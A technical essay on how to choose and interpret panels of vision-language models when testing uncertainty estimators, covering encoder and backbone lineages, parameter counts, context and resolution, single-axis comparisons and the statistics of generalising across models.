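A test can expose an estimator's dependence on one architecture only if it includes a model that lacks what the estimator relies on. The choice of test models, known as the panel, therefore limits which dependences a study can find. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain how they chose theirs. They wanted their cross-model claims to mean something, and did not aim to cover any single architectural axis (one respect in which models differ, such as encoder or size) as fully as possible. They argue that an estimator which works on all five models must generalise across vision encoders, language backbones and sizes instead of exploiting the properties of one architecture. They took these specifications from the developers' published configuration files:

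| Model | Vision encoder | Input resolution (pixels) | Language backbone | Type | Parameters | Hidden width | Layers | Context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL ViT | dynamic | Qwen3-VL-Text | dense | 8.0B | 4,096 | 36 | 256K |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 336 | Vicuna-13B (Llama) | dense | 13.0B | 5,120 | 40 | 4K |
| InternVL3.5-14B | InternViT-300M | 448 | Qwen3-14B | dense | 15.1B | 5,120 | 40 | 40K |
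| Gemma-3-27B | SigLIP | 896 | Gemma 3 | dense | 27.0B | 5,376 | 62 | 128K |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | SigLIP-SO400M | 384 | DeepSeekMoE | mixture of experts | 4.5B active | 2,560 | 30 | 4K |

The five models look very different here, but the argument also depends on their being reasonably independent examples of VLM design. A specification table can't establish that, because it doesn't show where the components came from.

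### Two encoder lineages, not three

Khanmohammadi and colleagues count three encoder lineages, meaning groups of encoders descended from the same trained weights or design. These are CLIP, an OpenAI encoder trained to match images with their captions; SigLIP, Google's variation on the same idea; and Qwen3-VL's own encoder. They leave InternViT-300M out of this count, although it is in their table. Judging by the technical reports for the models and encoders, there are only two lineages.

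Qwen3-VL's encoder belongs to the SigLIP family. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Alibaba started from the official SigLIP 2 weights and continued training them on images of varying sizes. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes an encoder that keeps the original SigLIP architecture so that existing users can swap in the new weights. Its training images came from WebLI, a collection of web images and text that was also the source for the original SigLIP, according to *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023). The encoders of Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek-VL2 all have 27 layers, 16 attention heads and vectors of 1,152 numbers. Qwen3-VL shares a design and a source of training data with the other two models, though perhaps not the weights themselves.

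InternViT-300M should be grouped with CLIP. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mini-InternVL*, initialised it with the weights of CLIP ViT-L at 336 pixels, the encoder listed for LLaVA-NeXT, and trained it to imitate the hidden states of a much larger encoder, InternViT-6B. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, add that they used the CLIP weights only "where applicable", because the two architectures differ somewhat. They then attached the encoder to a language model and trained it further on predicting text. The shared ancestry is a reason to doubt that the two encoders are independent, but after so much retraining InternViT-300M may process images quite differently from CLIP.

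Both lineages began with training that matches images to text. Most panels will share this property for a practical reason. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), which describes another open VLM, compares two encoders of about 300 million parameters in the same setting. It reports that DINOv3, which excels at purely visual tasks, learned slowly because its features were not aligned with language. An estimator could depend on a language-aligned encoder and still pass when tested on all five of these models.

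### A shared backbone

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, built the 14B model on Qwen3-14B, while Qwen3-VL-8B uses a smaller backbone from the same series. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one tokenizer, one basic design and one training collection of about 36 trillion tokens for the whole series. The 8B and 14B models differ mainly in size. The panel therefore has four backbone lineages for its five models:

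| | Qwen3 | Llama | Gemma 3 | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-derived encoder | InternVL3.5-14B | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | – | – |
| SigLIP-type encoder | Qwen3-VL-8B | – | Gemma-3-27B | DeepSeek-VL2 |

No two models share both lineages, which is a strength of the panel. But each model shares one lineage with at least one other model, so results on different models may not be independent. CCPS, for example, had its two lowest AUROCs on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the two models with Qwen3 backbones. If something in Qwen3 caused both low scores, they count as one failure.

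### Active and total parameters

The 4.5 billion parameters listed for DeepSeek-VL2 are the ones it uses for any one token. *DeepSeek-VL2* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model has 27 billion parameters, of which 4.1 billion are active. The encoder adds another 0.4 billion active parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token through six of its 72 small networks, plus two more that process every token.

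The panel's stated range, "from 4.5B activated to 27B", compares the active parameters of one model with the total parameters of another. By total parameters, DeepSeek-VL2 is about the same size as Gemma-3-27B (both have roughly 27.4 billion with their encoders), and the smallest model is Qwen3-VL-8B. The right count depends on the claim. Active parameters largely determine how much computation a model does per token, while total parameters matter more for how much it can store. Anyone claiming that an estimator works on both small and large models should say which count they are using.

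### Context length as a specification

The models' listed context lengths, the maximum number of tokens each can handle at once, run from 4K to 256K, but the benchmark uses almost none of this range. Its questions average 18 words, the longest has 704, and no answer exceeds 64 tokens. The kitchen photograph from earlier takes up 300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so a typical question about it would fill little more than 0.1% of the model's context. Khanmohammadi and colleagues shrink images to at most 2,048 pixels on the longer side. A square image of that size takes up 4,096 tokens in Qwen3-VL, and even with the longest question it would fill only about 2% of the context.

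Longer questions would not solve the problem, because all five models have to answer the same questions, and each question has to fit into the 4K context of LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL2. In any panel with shared inputs, the shortest context limits what can be tested in the other models.

The listed maximum is also a poor guide to how much a model was trained on long inputs. Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL on sequences of 262,144 tokens only in the last of four pretraining stages, which accounted for about 5% of the training tokens. The configuration file for InternVL3.5-14B lists a maximum of 40K tokens, but Wang and colleagues trained the model on sequences of at most 32K.

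Short prompts can hide an architectural difference that matters to an estimator. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that five of every six attention layers are local and span only 1,024 tokens. An image takes up 256 tokens, so in this benchmark the span usually includes the image, the question and the answer. If 2,000 tokens of text came between the image and the answer, most layers could no longer attend to the image directly. A probe trained on short prompts would then read hidden states computed under quite different conditions.

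Testing the effect of context length requires holding the model fixed and lengthening the input. For example, a researcher could ask Qwen3-VL 2,000 questions about single photographs, showing it the right photograph alone, then at a random position among 10, 50 and 200 unrelated ones. At 300 tokens each, 200 photographs add 60,000 tokens. At every length, the researcher would compare a probe trained on the short inputs with one retrained at that length.

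If only the first probe gets worse, the hidden states still contain the information and the probe needs new training data. If both get worse, the information may have weakened or moved to another layer or token. The model will probably also make more mistakes as the input grows. A change in accuracy can worsen calibration by itself, so AUROC is the better first measure.

*VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether VLMs can understand long texts supplied as images, could provide harder material for such a test, but a researcher would have to add the confidence scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues list multi-turn reasoning, long captions and video among the settings they did not cover.

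### Resolution matters on some questions and not others

The resolution column lists 384 pixels for DeepSeek-VL2, but this is the size of one tile. Wu and colleagues cut a large image into as many as nine tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole, which gives between 421 and about 2,100 image tokens. InternVL3.5 also uses tiles, with 256 tokens for each. Gemma-3 resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels and produces 256 vectors, unless the user turns on cropping.

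Whether these policies matter depends on the images. The table below applies Qwen3-VL's rule, one token for every 32 by 32 pixels, to the median width and height in three of the test datasets.

| Dataset | Share of test questions | Median image size | Qwen3-VL tokens | Gemma-3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (everyday photographs) | 41% | 500 × 406 | about 200 | 256 |
| POPE (is this object present?) | 29% | 640 × 480 | 300 | 256 |
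| MME-Finance (financial charts) | 3% | 1,604 × 1,368 | about 2,140 | 256 |

The two models use similar numbers of tokens for everyday photographs, but Qwen3-VL uses about eight times as many as the other for financial charts. The panel therefore varies resolution in a way that could affect an estimator, but mainly on a small share of the test questions. A score pooled over all 30,514 questions provides very little evidence about the effect of resolution. The scores for MME-Finance alone are more useful, although charts differ from photographs in many other ways.

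### Why a failure on one model is hard to explain

If an estimator works on four of the models and fails on DeepSeek-VL2, no analysis of the five results can establish whether the mixture-of-experts design is responsible. DeepSeek-VL2 is the only model in the panel with that design, but it also has the narrowest hidden state, the fewest layers and the fewest active parameters. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also had to run it at lower numerical precision than the rest, because its vision encoder is unstable otherwise. These differences always occur together in this panel, so their effects are confounded.

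Five scores can determine at most five quantities, such as an average and the effects of four differences. The specification table has eight columns of differences and omits others. For example, LLaVA-NeXT does not reliably follow a system message (an instruction placed before the user's turn), so the request for a brief answer went at the end of the question instead. Gao and colleagues also included GQA in the training data for InternViT-300M, InternVL's encoder, which may therefore have been trained on some of the benchmark's images.

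Answer length varies even more. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 received the same instruction in the same place, to give "brief, complete answers". On the GQA test questions, Qwen3-VL's answers averaged 1.1 words and InternVL3.5's averaged 31.4. An estimator that averages over the tokens of an answer therefore uses about one token for Qwen3-VL and dozens for InternVL3.5. If it does badly on InternVL3.5, the cause could be the model's verbosity, which a different prompt might change, rather than its encoder or backbone.

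A varied panel can sometimes rule out a simple explanation. Qwen3 is the first Qwen generation to use QK-norm, which normalises the query and key vectors that attention compares. QK-norm is not enough on its own to cause the two low CCPS scores, because Gemma-3 also uses it and CCPS did much better there, with an AUROC of 68.5. QK-norm could still contribute in combination with something else.

Tracing a failure to one component requires models that differ only in that component. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares accuracy this way, pairing many encoders with the same language models. Replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 while keeping the same SigLIP 2 encoder raised average performance over eleven benchmarks by only 0.3 points, but raised the POPE score by 7.

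No two models in the five-model panel differ in only one component. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 come closest because their backbones are related, but they differ in backbone size, encoder, treatment of large images and much of their training. Only Qwen3-VL injects image vectors into several backbone layers, using a technique called DeepStack. Comparing successive versions of one family doesn't isolate a component either. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL Alibaba replaced a custom encoder with SigLIP 2, added DeepStack and changed how the model represents positions.

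The panel still suits its purpose, because testing varied models is a good way to discover that an estimator fails on some of them. Finding out why it fails takes a second experiment with more closely matched models.

### What the panel leaves out

Khanmohammadi and colleagues exclude closed models such as GPT-4V, Claude and Gemini because their method, BICR, needs hidden states, which the companies do not provide. All the probes need hidden states, but Self-Probing does not, so researchers could test it on closed models too.

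The panel also predates some current open-weight models. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) tests Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. It also tests GLM-4.5V, which has 12 billion active parameters and 106 billion in total, nearly four times as many as the largest models in the panel.

Newer versions of the same families would still leave some designs untested. All five models place image vectors in the same sequence as the text. Gao and colleagues describe two alternatives. One adds extra layers to the language model to bring in visual features. The other, used in Fuyu and Chameleon, processes both images and text in a single network with no separate encoder. An estimator that uses attention to image tokens might need redesigning for the first, and one that uses the vision encoder's output could not be applied to the second.

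The panel also lacks models that reason at length before answering. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants, and the panel uses the non-thinking ones. With a limit of 64 tokens, a thinking model would rarely reach its answer. An estimator that reads the last token of the prompt might also do worse on a thinking model, because the model would do much of its reasoning after that token.

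### How to pick a panel

The problems with this panel suggest a procedure for choosing another one. Most of it requires only reading technical reports and running a few hundred questions.

1. List the components of each candidate model. Besides the encoder and backbone, the list should include how the image enters the backbone, both parameter counts, numerical precision, the prompt format and the typical length of an answer. The last of these has to come from a trial run, since no configuration file contains it.

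2. Trace each component to the weights it started from. Names are a poor guide. Kimi-VL, for example, has an encoder called MoonViT, but *VTCBench* notes that its developers started from SigLIP-SO-400M. Adding Kimi-VL to the five models would contribute a second mixture of experts and a fourth encoder of the SigLIP type.

3. Replace near-duplicates, or match them closely enough to be informative. Wang and colleagues also released InternVL3.5-20B-A4B, which combines InternViT-300M with GPT-OSS-20B. Using it in place of the 14B version would give the panel five backbone lineages. It is also a mixture of experts, so that design would no longer occur only in DeepSeek-VL2. Similarly, replacing Qwen3-VL with Qwen2.5-VL would bring in a third encoder lineage, at the price of testing an older model. A researcher more interested in the effect of the vision side could keep Qwen3-VL-8B and pair it with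 InternVL3.5-8B, whose backbone is Qwen3-8B. The two backbones would then match in size as well as lineage, although their later training would still differ.

4. Check that the questions make each axis matter. For resolution, this means counting the image tokens each model produces on the actual test images. For context length, it means measuring how much of the available context the inputs fill. If an axis makes no difference to the inputs, the researcher can add questions that use it or remove it from the claim. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' results can support a claim about different encoders and backbones on short questions, but they cannot support one about context lengths from 4K to 256K.

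## What varying one axis shows and what it hides

To find out why an estimator fails on a particular VLM, a researcher can change one axis and keep the rest as constant as possible. Seifi and colleagues chose their twelve models for this purpose and tested them on questions from five benchmarks. The models come from two series, InternVL and Qwen-VL, with two generations of each and three sizes of each generation, so a reader can compare a 2B model with a 72B model from the same generation, or an older model with a newer one of about the same size.

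### Kernel language entropy

The best estimator on average was kernel language entropy (KLE), a refinement of semantic entropy. Both start with ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1. Semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups, so two answers either mean the same thing or do not. KLE allows partial agreement. For each pair of answers $i$ and $j$, a language model judges whether $i$ entails $j$ and whether $j$ entails $i$, and the number of "yes" verdicts (0, 1 or 2) becomes the weight $W_{ij}$ of a link between them. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each answer's total link weight, the score is:

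$$L = D - W, \qquad K = \frac{e^{-tL}}{\mathrm{tr}(e^{-tL})}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\mathrm{tr}(K\log K)$$

Seifi and colleagues set $t$ to 0.3. Ten identical answers then score 0.15, and ten answers with no links between them score 2.30.

Suppose a VLM answers "a mug" five times and "a red mug" five times. "A red mug" entails "a mug" but not the reverse, so semantic entropy puts the answers in two groups and gives 0.69. It also gives 0.69 for five answers of "a mug" and five of "a bowl", which is a much more serious disagreement. KLE gives 0.61 in the first case and 1.37 in the second.

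### What changes with size

The table shows the AUROC of three estimators at each size, averaged over the benchmarks. Entropy here means the highest token entropy in an answer generated at a temperature of 1.

| Generation | Sizes | P(True) | KLE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 2B, 8B, 26B | 0.61, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.75 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2B, 8B, 38B | 0.71, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.72, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.66 |
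| Qwen2-VL | 2B, 7B, 72B | 0.65, 0.70, 0.77 | 0.71, 0.75, 0.77 | 0.65, 0.69, 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 8B, 32B | 0.66, 0.72, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.63 |
| Average | small, medium, large | 0.66, 0.71, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.75, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.68, 0.68 |

P(True), which prompts the model to say whether its own answer is right, improves with size in all four generations. The gain ranges from 0.03 in InternVL3.5 to 0.13 in InternVL2. The 0.03 gain may be noise. Seifi and colleagues weight six question sets equally, and one has only 60 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each model's average a standard error of roughly 0.015.

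KLE rises by 0.06 from the smallest to the largest Qwen2-VL model but falls by 0.05 in Qwen3-VL, so it looks unaffected by size when the two generations are combined. The reversal is sharper for semantic entropy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its AUROC goes from 0.74 to 0.84 to 0.89 as Qwen2-VL grows, and from 0.80 to 0.74 to 0.67 as Qwen3-VL grows. Testing only one generation would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other, even though the same company built both.

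Models of different sizes can also have different vision encoders. According to the developers' model cards, the largest InternVL2 and InternVL3.5 models have a vision encoder of about six billion parameters, while the smaller ones have an encoder of 300 million. Part of InternVL's improvement could therefore come from better vision. Qwen2-VL is a cleaner test because it has the same encoder at every size, and its P(True) score still rises by 0.12 with size.

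Changing only a model's size still changes both how it judges answers and which answers it has to judge. A larger model's remaining mistakes might be easier to spot. To separate these effects, a researcher could have the 2B and 72B models each judge both sets of answers. If the 72B model judged the 2B model's answers better than the 2B model did, its judgement would have improved. If the two models judged each set equally well, any difference in how well they judge their own answers would come from the answers.

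### What two series can establish about model family

Seifi and colleagues conclude that AUROC depends largely on the choice of method and that model family, size and generation have limited effect. They point out that average AUROC ranges from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models. These ranges are not comparable, because the range for methods covers every estimator they tested, including weak ones, whereas each model's average covers only the three estimators in the table above. Those three average between 0.67 and 0.74, which is about the same spread as between models.

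The 36 scores in the table allow a fairer comparison. The choice of estimator accounts for about 40% of the variation among them, and the choice of model for about 28%. The remaining 32% comes from particular pairings of estimator and model, such as KLE doing unusually badly on Qwen3-VL-32B, and from noise. The pairings matter most for judging whether an estimator generalises, because they are the cases in which its performance depends on the model.

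By family, the six InternVL models average 0.71 and the six Qwen-VL models average 0.70. This is good evidence that these two series differ little on average, but very weak evidence about families in general, because two series give only one comparison and a third could score very differently from both. The two series are also related. The model cards list InternLM backbones for the three InternVL2 models, but the three InternVL3.5 models have Qwen3 backbones, so nine of the twelve models are built on Qwen language models.

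Models with the same backbone can still give different results. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL have Qwen3 backbones of matching size at all three scales. P(True) differs by 0.05 between the two smallest models and by 0.01 between the larger pairs. KLE is almost equal at the smallest size but 0.06 higher for InternVL3.5 at the largest. Because the backbones match, these differences must come from the vision side or from later training.

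Another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judges entailment for KLE, semantic entropy and two other methods that compare sampled answers. If it misjudges a certain kind of phrasing, the mistake affects all four methods, as Seifi and colleagues acknowledge. It might also interpret answers from related models more reliably than answers from others. Neither problem can explain the reversal on ScienceQA, where answers are grouped by the option chosen. For the other benchmarks, repeating the judgements on the stored answers with a model from another family would show whether the choice of judge affects the results.

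### Answer length decides which estimator wins

The clearest single-axis result in the study comes from changing the instruction while keeping the model. MM-Vet is a set of 218 questions with free-form answers. Seifi and colleagues asked every model for only the final answer, then asked the same questions again and requested a detailed one. Accuracy was 55.4% and 54.6%, so the models did about equally well both times, but the order of the estimators changed:

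| Estimator | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| KLE | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Entropy is a less reliable signal of correctness for long answers because they contain many tokens whose uncertainty has little to do with whether the answer is right, such as the choice between two ways of starting a sentence. P(True) improves with longer answers, probably because a full answer gives the model more to assess than a single word. Seifi and colleagues also removed the options from multiple-choice questions while keeping the answers short. This changed the AUROC of entropy by only 0.03, so answer length matters more than question format.

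Across all the benchmarks, entropy nearly matches KLE on short answers (0.75 and 0.76) and needs two passes through the model instead of eleven. P(True) is best on answers of about a sentence, at 0.72. On longer answers KLE leads with 0.74, but in the largest models P(True) scores 0.76 and KLE scores 0.72.

These results matter for the diverse five-model panel, where InternVL3.5's answers were far longer than Qwen3-VL's. A researcher should compare answers of similar length before attributing a difference between those two models to architecture.

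Seifi and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule that uses entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. The rule also flags an answer if the model replies "unknown" when allowed to. Its average AUROC is 0.79, compared with 0.74 for KLE alone. The five-word limit is the same for all twelve models, so this is evidence that settings transfer within the two series. However, they chose the limit to match the answer lengths in the same benchmarks they then used to test the rule.

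### Why entropy needs a higher temperature

As mentioned earlier, entropy ranked short answers much worse at the answering temperature of 0.1 than at 1. The model divides its logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the first has a logit 1 higher than the second. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability is 0.73. At 0.1, the gap becomes 10 and the probability 0.99995, so the entropy is close to zero even though the model was uncertain.

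The software settings probably make this worse. Seifi and colleagues compute entropy after a filter that keeps only the most probable tokens, up to 90% of the total probability. In the two-token case at a temperature of 0.1, if one token leads by more than 0.22 logits, the filter keeps only that token and the entropy is exactly zero. All such answers tie, so no threshold can separate them. At a temperature of 1, the lead must exceed 2.2 logits for this to happen. Without the filter, the lower temperature would shrink the entropies in this simple case but not change their order.

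Their remedy is to generate a second answer at a temperature of 1 and measure its entropy, while still giving the user the first. The second answer may differ in wording as well as temperature, so computing unfiltered entropy on the original answer would show how much of the gain needs a second answer. This check matters for generalisation because typical logit leads may differ between models, so a temperature that suits one could produce many ties in another.

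### Whether larger models are better at uncertainty

Two other studies appear to disagree about model size, but they measured different properties. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 VLMs on six multiple-choice datasets and concluded that larger models have consistently better uncertainty quantification. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from three families on questions about medical images and found that overconfidence persisted at every size from 2B to 38B.

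Azad and colleagues used conformal prediction, which gives a set of options instead of one answer. They ran each model on half of the questions and found a cutoff $\hat q$ that would keep the correct option 90% of the time. On the other half, they kept every option whose probability was high enough:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y\mid x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

They repeated this with two other scoring rules. Their main measure is the average number of options in the set, and smaller is better. By this measure, InternVL3 improved from 4.6 options at 1B to 3.7 at 8B, and Gemma 3 from 4.6 at 4B to 4.1 at 27B. LLaVA-1.5 hardly changed, with 4.9 at 7B and 4.8 at 13B.

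Set size depends heavily on accuracy and can rank two models in the opposite order from AUROC. For example, one model could be right on 92% of four-option questions and always give its choice a probability of 0.97 and the other options 0.01 each. One option per question is enough to include the right answer 90% of the time, which is the best possible result. But the model's confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5. A second model could be right 60% of the time, giving its choice 0.95 when it is right, and giving its choice 0.40 and the other options 0.20 each when it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it needs an average of 2.2 options per question.

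Set size does not measure calibration either. Azad and colleagues also treat low entropy as a sign of good uncertainty estimates, and Gemma 3 27B has the lowest in their comparison, an average of 0.071 over the answer options. Entropy that low is possible only if the model gives its top choice an average probability of at least 0.93. Its accuracy is 54%, so the model that scores best on entropy is overconfident by at least 39 percentage points.

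Byun and colleagues measured that kind of gap directly. They sampled 20 answers to each question and took the level of agreement as the model's confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 |
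| InternVL3-38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 |

Calibration improved in 8 of 15 comparisons between neighbouring model sizes in the same family and worsened in 7, with each type of question compared separately. In Qwen3-VL, confidence rose along with accuracy, so the larger models were right more often but just as overconfident.

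Both studies can therefore be correct. The medical setting probably doesn't explain their different results, since one of the datasets used by Azad and colleagues is also medical and the larger Gemma and InternVL models had smaller sets there too. The studies share only one size step, InternVL3 from 2B to 8B, and both measures improved on it. Set size fell from 4.1 to 3.7, and the confidence gap fell from 0.220 to 0.192.

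Byun and colleagues also report AUROC, and their results suggest that model family matters. On open-ended questions, agreement between samples scored 0.764 on InternVL3-8B and 0.643 on Qwen3-VL-8B. The order reversed for confidence stated in words, which scored 0.614 on InternVL3 and 0.710 on Qwen3-VL. The prompts differed, so the answers were not identical, but a reversal this large suggests that the better method depends on the family. Averaging the two methods would hide most of the difference between the models, giving 0.69 for InternVL3 and 0.68 for Qwen3-VL.

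How a model was trained may also matter. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three categories of VLM and found that stated confidence was better calibrated in models that reason with images before answering. Comparing sizes within one family of ordinary models would not show this difference.

### Swapping one component

A third design is to train new VLMs that are identical except for one component. Several groups have done so to study accuracy.

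In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) reproduced LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a language model derived from Llama. They then changed one design choice at a time. To compare encoders, they tried CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and an ordinary image classifier, all of similar size. They kept the training data, random initialisation and order of the training batches the same. CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained with text, led to clearly better VLMs than the other two. The team released the weights of every model they trained.

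Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-MORE*, varied the backbone by joining the same CLIP encoder to five language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the type of connector, training data and training settings the same. They also replaced the encoder in their best models with DINOv2, SigLIP or SigLIP 2. Their code and trained models are public.

Two features of this collection would suit a study of confidence. First, the five VLMs are almost equally accurate on some benchmarks, at 62.1% to 64.2% on GQA and 85.1% to 86.8% on POPE, so differences in calibration would not simply reflect differences in accuracy, as they often do between commercial families. Second, two of the backbones are Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. They have the same architecture, so a difference between them would point to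 training as the cause.

*Cambrian-1* (2024) compares a larger set of vision encoders, more than twenty, in a pipeline developed from LLaVA's code. Its finished models are public, but they are less useful as a matched set because each combines four encoders and the backbone changes with model size.

All three projects measured accuracy but not confidence, so a researcher would have to add the confidence scores. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent with older models that match images with text but do not write answers. It compared the calibration of 35 such models, with different encoders and training data, when used as image classifiers. Rescaling the logits with a single temperature reduced their average ECE to about 0.05. These results do not show whether the same encoders affect confidence once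 a language model writes the answer.

Karamcheti and colleagues trained these VLMs on the LLaVA-1.5 data mixture, which includes questions from GQA, the dataset Khanmohammadi and colleagues used to train their probes. A probe trained on those questions might learn to recognise what the VLM has memorised, so a researcher reusing these VLMs should train probes on another dataset.

### Two encoders by two backbones

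Changing the encoder while keeping the same backbone cannot show whether the encoder's effect depends on the backbone. Testing that requires at least four VLMs, for example CLIP and SigLIP each combined with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All four would share a training recipe and answer the same questions, and the researcher would fit the estimator separately to each.

Let $y_{CL}$ be the estimator's AUROC on the VLM with CLIP and Llama, and so on for the other three. The average effects of switching to SigLIP and switching to Gemma are:

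$$E = \tfrac12\bigl[(y_{SL}-y_{CL})+(y_{SG}-y_{CG})\bigr], \qquad B = \tfrac12\bigl[(y_{CG}-y_{CL})+(y_{SG}-y_{SL})\bigr]$$

The interaction is the difference between the effect of the encoder with Gemma and its effect with Llama:

$$I = (y_{SG}-y_{CG})-(y_{SL}-y_{CL})$$

Here are two invented sets of results.

| | CLIP + Llama | SigLIP + Llama | CLIP + Gemma | SigLIP + Gemma | $E$ | $B$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
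| Case 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

In the first case, the effects of the encoder and the backbone add up, so a study with Llama alone would have measured the encoder's effect correctly. In the second, the estimator works on three of the VLMs and performs worse only on the one that combines SigLIP and Gemma. A study with Llama alone would show no effect of the encoder, and a study with CLIP alone would show no effect of the backbone. Both results would be accurate, but together they would suggest, wrongly, that the estimator also works on the fourth VLM.

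Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If each AUROC has an independent standard error of 0.01, the standard error is 0.01 for $E$ and $B$ but 0.02 for $I$, so an interaction would have to reach about 0.04 to be distinguishable from noise. Each VLM also comes from a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed might change the score. The researcher should therefore train at least two copies of each combination. They should also score all the answers with a simple baseline such as entropy, to check whether one VLM's errors are harder to detect.

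Even a perfect result would show only which component matters, not which of its properties. Gemma-2-9B differs from Llama-3.1-8B in width, depth, tokenizer and training data, and SigLIP usually divides an image into a different number of tokens than CLIP does. Finding out which of these differences matters would take further swaps.

### The case for single-axis studies, and the reply

A single-axis study can identify a cause, which a diverse panel usually can't. The MM-Vet comparison is convincing because the model, questions and images stayed the same, so little except the requested length could have changed the ranking of the estimators. The size trend in P(True) would also have been hard to find in a panel of unrelated models, where size is confounded with other differences.

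A claim about one model family also needs evidence only from that family. Suppose a company already uses Qwen3-VL-8B and is considering the 32B version. It needs to know that P(True) improved from 0.72 to 0.75 between those two models and that KLE fell from 0.72 to 0.68. Results from LLaVA or Gemma would not help it decide, and the average over all twelve models would mislead it, because that average shows KLE hardly changing with size.

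But a cause found in one family may not work the same way in another. The results above support this objection, since KLE's size trend reversed between two generations of Qwen-VL, and the better of two estimators changed between InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL. Component swaps have a similar problem, because VLMs trained on LLaVA's relatively small dataset may not behave like commercial ones that had far more training.

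The objection limits what researchers can claim from a causal finding, but it does not refute the finding. P(True) improved with size in four generations, and the encoder stayed the same across sizes in Qwen2-VL, so size probably helps in these two series. Researchers would have to repeat the size comparison in unrelated families to extend the claim to VLMs in general. LLaVA-NeXT would be a good place to start, because its confidence gap widened from 0.206 to 0.279 with size and its backbone does not come from the Qwen3 series.

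## How far results on a few models carry

Extending a finding from the models in a study to VLMs in general is a statistical inference, and its strength depends mainly on how many models the study included. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study is a useful example because they report every model's result. Their probe, BICR, had a higher AUROC than all seven rival estimators on each of the five VLMs, and they report that its lead over each of the four trained rivals is significant, with p below 0.001. The lead on these five models is clear, but readers could take a p-value that small as much stronger evidence about other models than five results can provide.

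### What counts as one observation

Each AUROC is based on about 30,000 questions and, for a trained estimator, five training runs with different random seeds. More questions make the score for that model more precise, and more seeds show how much the score varies between training runs, but neither shows how well the estimator would work on another model.

Let $d_j$ be the difference between two estimators' AUROCs on model $j$, averaged over $s$ seeds and $n$ questions. If these sources of variation are independent, the average difference over $m$ models has the variance:

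$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n}\right)$$

Only a larger $m$ reduces the first term, which is usually the largest. An AUROC near 80 from 30,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.25 points if 70% of the answers are correct. But BICR's lead over InternalInspector, the estimator that reads every layer, has a standard deviation of 3.1 points across the five models, and adding seeds and questions would hardly change that.

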